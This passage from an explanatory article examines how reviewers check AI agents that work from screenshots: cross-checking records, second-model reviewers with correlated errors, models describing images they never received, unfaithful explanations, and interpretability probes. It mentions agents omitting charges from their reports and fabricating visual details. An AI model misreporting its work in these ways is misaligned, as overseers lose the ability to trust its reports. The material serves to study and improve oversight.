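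This approach misses harm that doesn't show in the final state. For example, an agent might paste a customer's medical details into a search box while booking an appointment. The appointment would be correct, and only a record of outgoing data would reveal the disclosure.

Omissions are also hard to see. When participants asked Magentic-UI to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, most of the wrong lists came from runs where it never scrolled through the appetiser section, although the heading was visible. A program that checks only whether the list exists, is in alphabetical order and has working links could pass one with half the recipes missing. To notice missing recipes, the reviewer needs another source for what should be on the list.

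### Comparing the agent's reading with another record

A second record is useful if it describes the same fact and bypasses the step where the agent's version went wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two ink cartridges for no more than $60. The agent orders them and reports a cost of $54. The reviewer has three records.

| Record | Cartridges | "Ink club" subscription | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
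| Screenshot the model received | $54.00 | Not shown | Not shown | $54.00 |
| Text of the same page | $54.00 | $4.99 a month, ticked in advance | Not shown | $58.99 |
| Shop's receipt | $54.00 | $4.99 | $6.00 | $64.99 |

The subscription is in the page text but not in the screenshot, perhaps because it was in a collapsed section. If the agent worked only from screenshots, the subscription wasn't in its input. If the agent also received the page text, it either failed to use the information or left it out of its report. The reviewer needs a log of the model's input to tell whether it included the page text. The delivery charge appears only on the receipt, so the shop must have added it later, possibly on a page that nobody saved.

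The best record depends on the question. The receipt shows what the shop charged, the page text shows what it had disclosed at that point, and the model input shows what information the agent received. A reviewer with only the screenshot would approve the order, while one with only the receipt might blame the agent for charges it had no way to see.

The records also become available at different times. Software can compare the page text with the agent's total before the agent clicks "buy", find a $4.99 difference and pause the order. The receipt arrives after payment, when the reviewer can only ask for a cancellation or refund. A $60 card limit would have blocked this $64.99 order, but with free delivery the total would have been $58.99, so the payment would have gone through and the subscription would have started.

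It is well established that screenshots and page text can leave out different things. Comparing the two catches fewer errors the more often both leave out the same thing, and there is much less evidence about how often that happens.

The comparison fails when the records share a source. If the shop's database contains the wrong price, the screenshot, page text and receipt will all show it. A dishonest shop can falsify all three, but it can't easily change the amount on the customer's bank statement. The agent's own log is the least independent record, because it usually records what the agent believed.

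A different kind of sensor can provide a more independent check. Suppose a warehouse agent counts 12 boxes on a pallet in a camera image. If each box weighs 2 kg and a scale under the pallet shows 22 kg of boxes, the agent has counted one too many. Boxes blocking one another from view don't affect the scale, but it would not detect a box containing the wrong product if the weight was right.

### Using a second model as the reviewer

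A second model can check every action, which a person rarely has time to do. Its value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent or the other reviewers.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of an agent's errors. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. If they miss exactly the same errors, they both miss 10% and the second reviewer adds nothing. For a miss rate $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the share that both miss is

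$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m) = 0.01 + 0.09\rho.$$

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.53 | 5.8% | 42% |
| 0.67 | 7.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The same arithmetic applies to an agent and a single reviewer. If each misreads 10% of screens, the last column gives the share of the agent's misread screens that the reviewer reads correctly.

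*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured the two middle correlations by comparing 17 open vision-language models from eight families on 20,001 questions about photographs. The average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. Some of this correlation may come from the questions, since several models can give the same sensible answer to an ambiguous question and all lose marks for it.

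The evidence is mixed. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations between models with different architectures on a test of college subjects, and high correlations only between models with the same architecture. A developer would therefore need to measure the correlation on the kind of work the agent does.

#### When two models give the same wrong answer

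If two models are both wrong but give different answers, their disagreement would still alert a person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice text questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

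If an agent and a reviewer from another family had the 10% error rates and 0.53 correlation in the table, the reviewer would be right in 42 of every 100 cases where the agent was wrong. If 60% of the reviewer's errors in the other 58 cases matched the agent's, the reviewer would give the same wrong answer in 35 cases and a different wrong answer in 23. Comparing their answers would then expose about two-thirds of the agent's errors, rather than the 90% or more expected if the models were independent. This example combines figures from visual and text tests, so it is not an estimate for any real pair.

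Buying the two models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and architectures. This suggests that using more accurate models won't solve the problem by itself, although they make fewer errors.

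A model that judges another model's answers tends to be too generous when both make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that is wrong about a question marks the correct answer as an error. So a weak reviewer can raise many false alarms about a strong agent.

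#### More reviewers, and different evidence

Adding models helps less than you would expect from their number. By one measure of how varied their errors were, Bugaud's 17 models were equivalent to only about three independent voters. Their weighted vote scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. Picking the models' best answer to each question would have scored 95.1%.

Part of the problem was that five models came from one family. A standard formula gives the number of independent voters that $n$ correlated ones are worth:

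$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.67} \approx 1.4.$$

An ordinary vote still counts that family five times. Methods that took families into account did better, but by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

A vote among models can even be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

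Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this applies to human forecasters too.

Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* includes examples in which three independently trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while ignoring the relevant part of the picture.

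Much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, so two models may miss different things. But adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, and if both models receive the same resized screenshot, neither can recover detail that resizing removed. In the purchase example, a second model with the same screenshot would also accept $54, while a reviewer running the same model as the agent would have a chance of finding the subscription if it received the page text. Giving the reviewer different evidence may therefore be more useful than choosing a different model.

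An extra reviewer can also add false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of correct actions, and a person investigates whenever either objects, the person will have to look at up to 10% of the correct actions.

### Asking the model what it saw

The simplest way to learn what a model saw is to ask it. This assumes that its description comes from the image and that its explanation mentions what influenced its decision, but recent tests cast doubt on both assumptions.

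*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking them questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details, including number plates and signs of disease, more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in tests of such models raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Nothing in the descriptions distinguished them from descriptions of real images.

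Newer models may do this less often. But a fluent description of a screenshot isn't evidence that the screenshot reached the model, and a failed upload could go unnoticed. A record of the files the model received would show whether the screenshot was among them.

Asking the model questions about the image is not a reliable alternative. Asadi and colleagues found that, even without the images or videos, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six visual benchmarks, because they could often work out the answer from the question. A better test is to change or remove the image and see whether the answer changes.

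*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used this approach to test explanations. For about 5,300 pairings of a picture with a question or statement, the researchers used an image editor to remove one object from the picture, such as a backpack. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to each possible answer before and after, $p_k$ and $p'_k$, using

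$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|.$$

If removing the object changes the probabilities from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the shift is 0.3. If a model's explanations reflect what influenced the model, they should mention the object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

Across eight open models, how much an object shifted the answer correlated only weakly with whether the explanation mentioned it. The average correlation was 0.26 to 0.30 when the model explained its answer afterwards and 0.13 to 0.20 when it reasoned before answering. Some explanations left out an object that had a large effect on the answer, while others mentioned one that hardly mattered.

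The researchers also tested their method by having people check 141 examples. The edit and description were correct in 88% of them, and the software correctly judged whether the explanation mentioned the object in 92%. In a separate test of one model, when it answered before explaining, passing a picture through the editor without removing anything caused an average shift of 0.035, compared with 0.096 for removing an object. Editing errors therefore account for some of the weak relationship, but probably not most of it.

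Some models now include visual steps in their reasoning, such as enlarged parts of the picture. These steps can also mislead a reviewer. According to *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), altering the visual steps barely changed the models' answers, while altering the written steps changed them a lot. So a close-up of the price in an agent's reasoning doesn't prove that the agent used the close-up.

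### Reading the model's internal representations

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model instead of relying on its account. A vision-language model turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, which then passes through the layers of its language network. At each layer, researchers can look for the words that the numbers most resemble.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) used this to investigate why models give wrong answers about an object's colour, material or shape. Suppose a traffic light is red but the model answers "green". At each layer, the researchers rank words by how well they match the patches showing the light, and calculate the share of other colours that rank below "red". If "red" ranks above nine of eleven other colours, the score is $9/11 \approx 0.82$. A simple classifier, or *probe*, combines the scores from all layers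 to decide whether the model holds evidence for "red". A second probe tests whether the model has located the traffic light.

The researchers checked the probes in several ways, using more than 6,000 photographs and two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

- Compared with labels in the image collection, the best combination of probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.
- Covering the object in increasingly heavy noise lowered the share of LLaVA's errors in which the probes found evidence from 86.5% to 10.4%.
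- Making the model pay more attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others.

They estimated that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probes are imperfect, they also calculated a lower limit. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, $u$ the share in which the probes find none, and $q$ the probability that they find none when it really is absent. Errors with no evidence contribute $(1-\mu)q$ to $u$, so

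$$u \ge (1-\mu)q, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{u}{q}.$$

The researchers estimated $q$ from pictures with noise over the object, assuming this would give a cautious figure. For LLaVA, $u$ is 15.6% and the published limit is 77.5%, which implies that $q$ is about 69%, since $1 - 0.156/0.693 \approx 77.5\%$. For Qwen, the limit is 61.0%.

This supports the earlier point that a wrong answer is weak evidence of lost detail. It also complicates oversight, because a model can represent the right information and fail to use it. Suppose a probe finds a minus sign in an agent's representation of "-$13", but the agent treats the offer as a price of $13. A reviewer who saw only the probe's result would wrongly conclude that the agent had understood the discount. The result would still help a developer by showing that larger screenshots wouldn't fix the error, since the agent already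 had the detail.

The method requires knowing where the object is and which answers are possible. That is easier for the colour of a traffic light than for an unexpected fee somewhere on a page. The experiments did not include small text or current commercial models.

#### Descriptions of what each patch contains

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require a list of possible answers. The researchers ran about three million image captions through a model's language network and stored the numbers it produced for words in context. For each patch of a new picture, they found the five stored words whose numbers were most similar to the patch's. A patch showing part of a church tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

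Across 15 models, this method produced at least one relevant description for an average of 68% of patches, compared with 24% and 32% for two older methods. GPT-5 classified the descriptions as relevant or not. On 1,020 examples, its agreement with human judgments was 0.68 after correcting for chance, where 1 would be perfect. For one picture containing text, the closest matches were the exact words shown, which is promising for screenshots.

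However, a relevant description can still be too vague for a reviewer. A description could count as relevant if it named a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture, so "price" might count for a patch showing "-$13". In two of the larger models, only 33% to 35% of patches had a relevant description. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions explained what the models went on to do.

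A patch's numbers may also contain information from other parts of the picture. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found that a network's representation of a bird's wing could predict features of its head almost as well as the representation of the head itself. Some review tools highlight the areas a model attended to. If the same mixing happens with screenshots, a highlighted price wouldn't prove that the agent relied on the price, because that patch could also carry information from the banner above it. Separating the parts before the network processed them greatly reduced the mixing, but it also prevented the network from using information from the other parts.

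#### Readable explanations with invented details

Other methods produce whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The study used text rather than images.

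To test whether the descriptions reflected something the model used, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme. The description suggested that the model was planning to end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal state. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is good evidence that the description captured part of the plan. The team also used descriptions to find faulty training data that explained why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian.

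But the descriptions often got the theme right and invented the details. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king the text never mentioned. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training did not make such false claims rarer. The researchers found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, so they mostly looked for repeated themes. Repeated themes may be enough to show that an agent suspects it is in a test, but not whether it registered $13 or -$13.

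These descriptions are difficult to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that models trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers may simply reconstruct the original text and answer from that. Such an answer could still help a reviewer who wants to know what text reached the agent, but it would mislead one who wants to know how the agent interpreted it, because the interpretation would be the reviewing model's own. Developers could test for this using pages where an agent is known to have misread the price, and count how often the readout gives the agent's wrong price rather than the one on the page.
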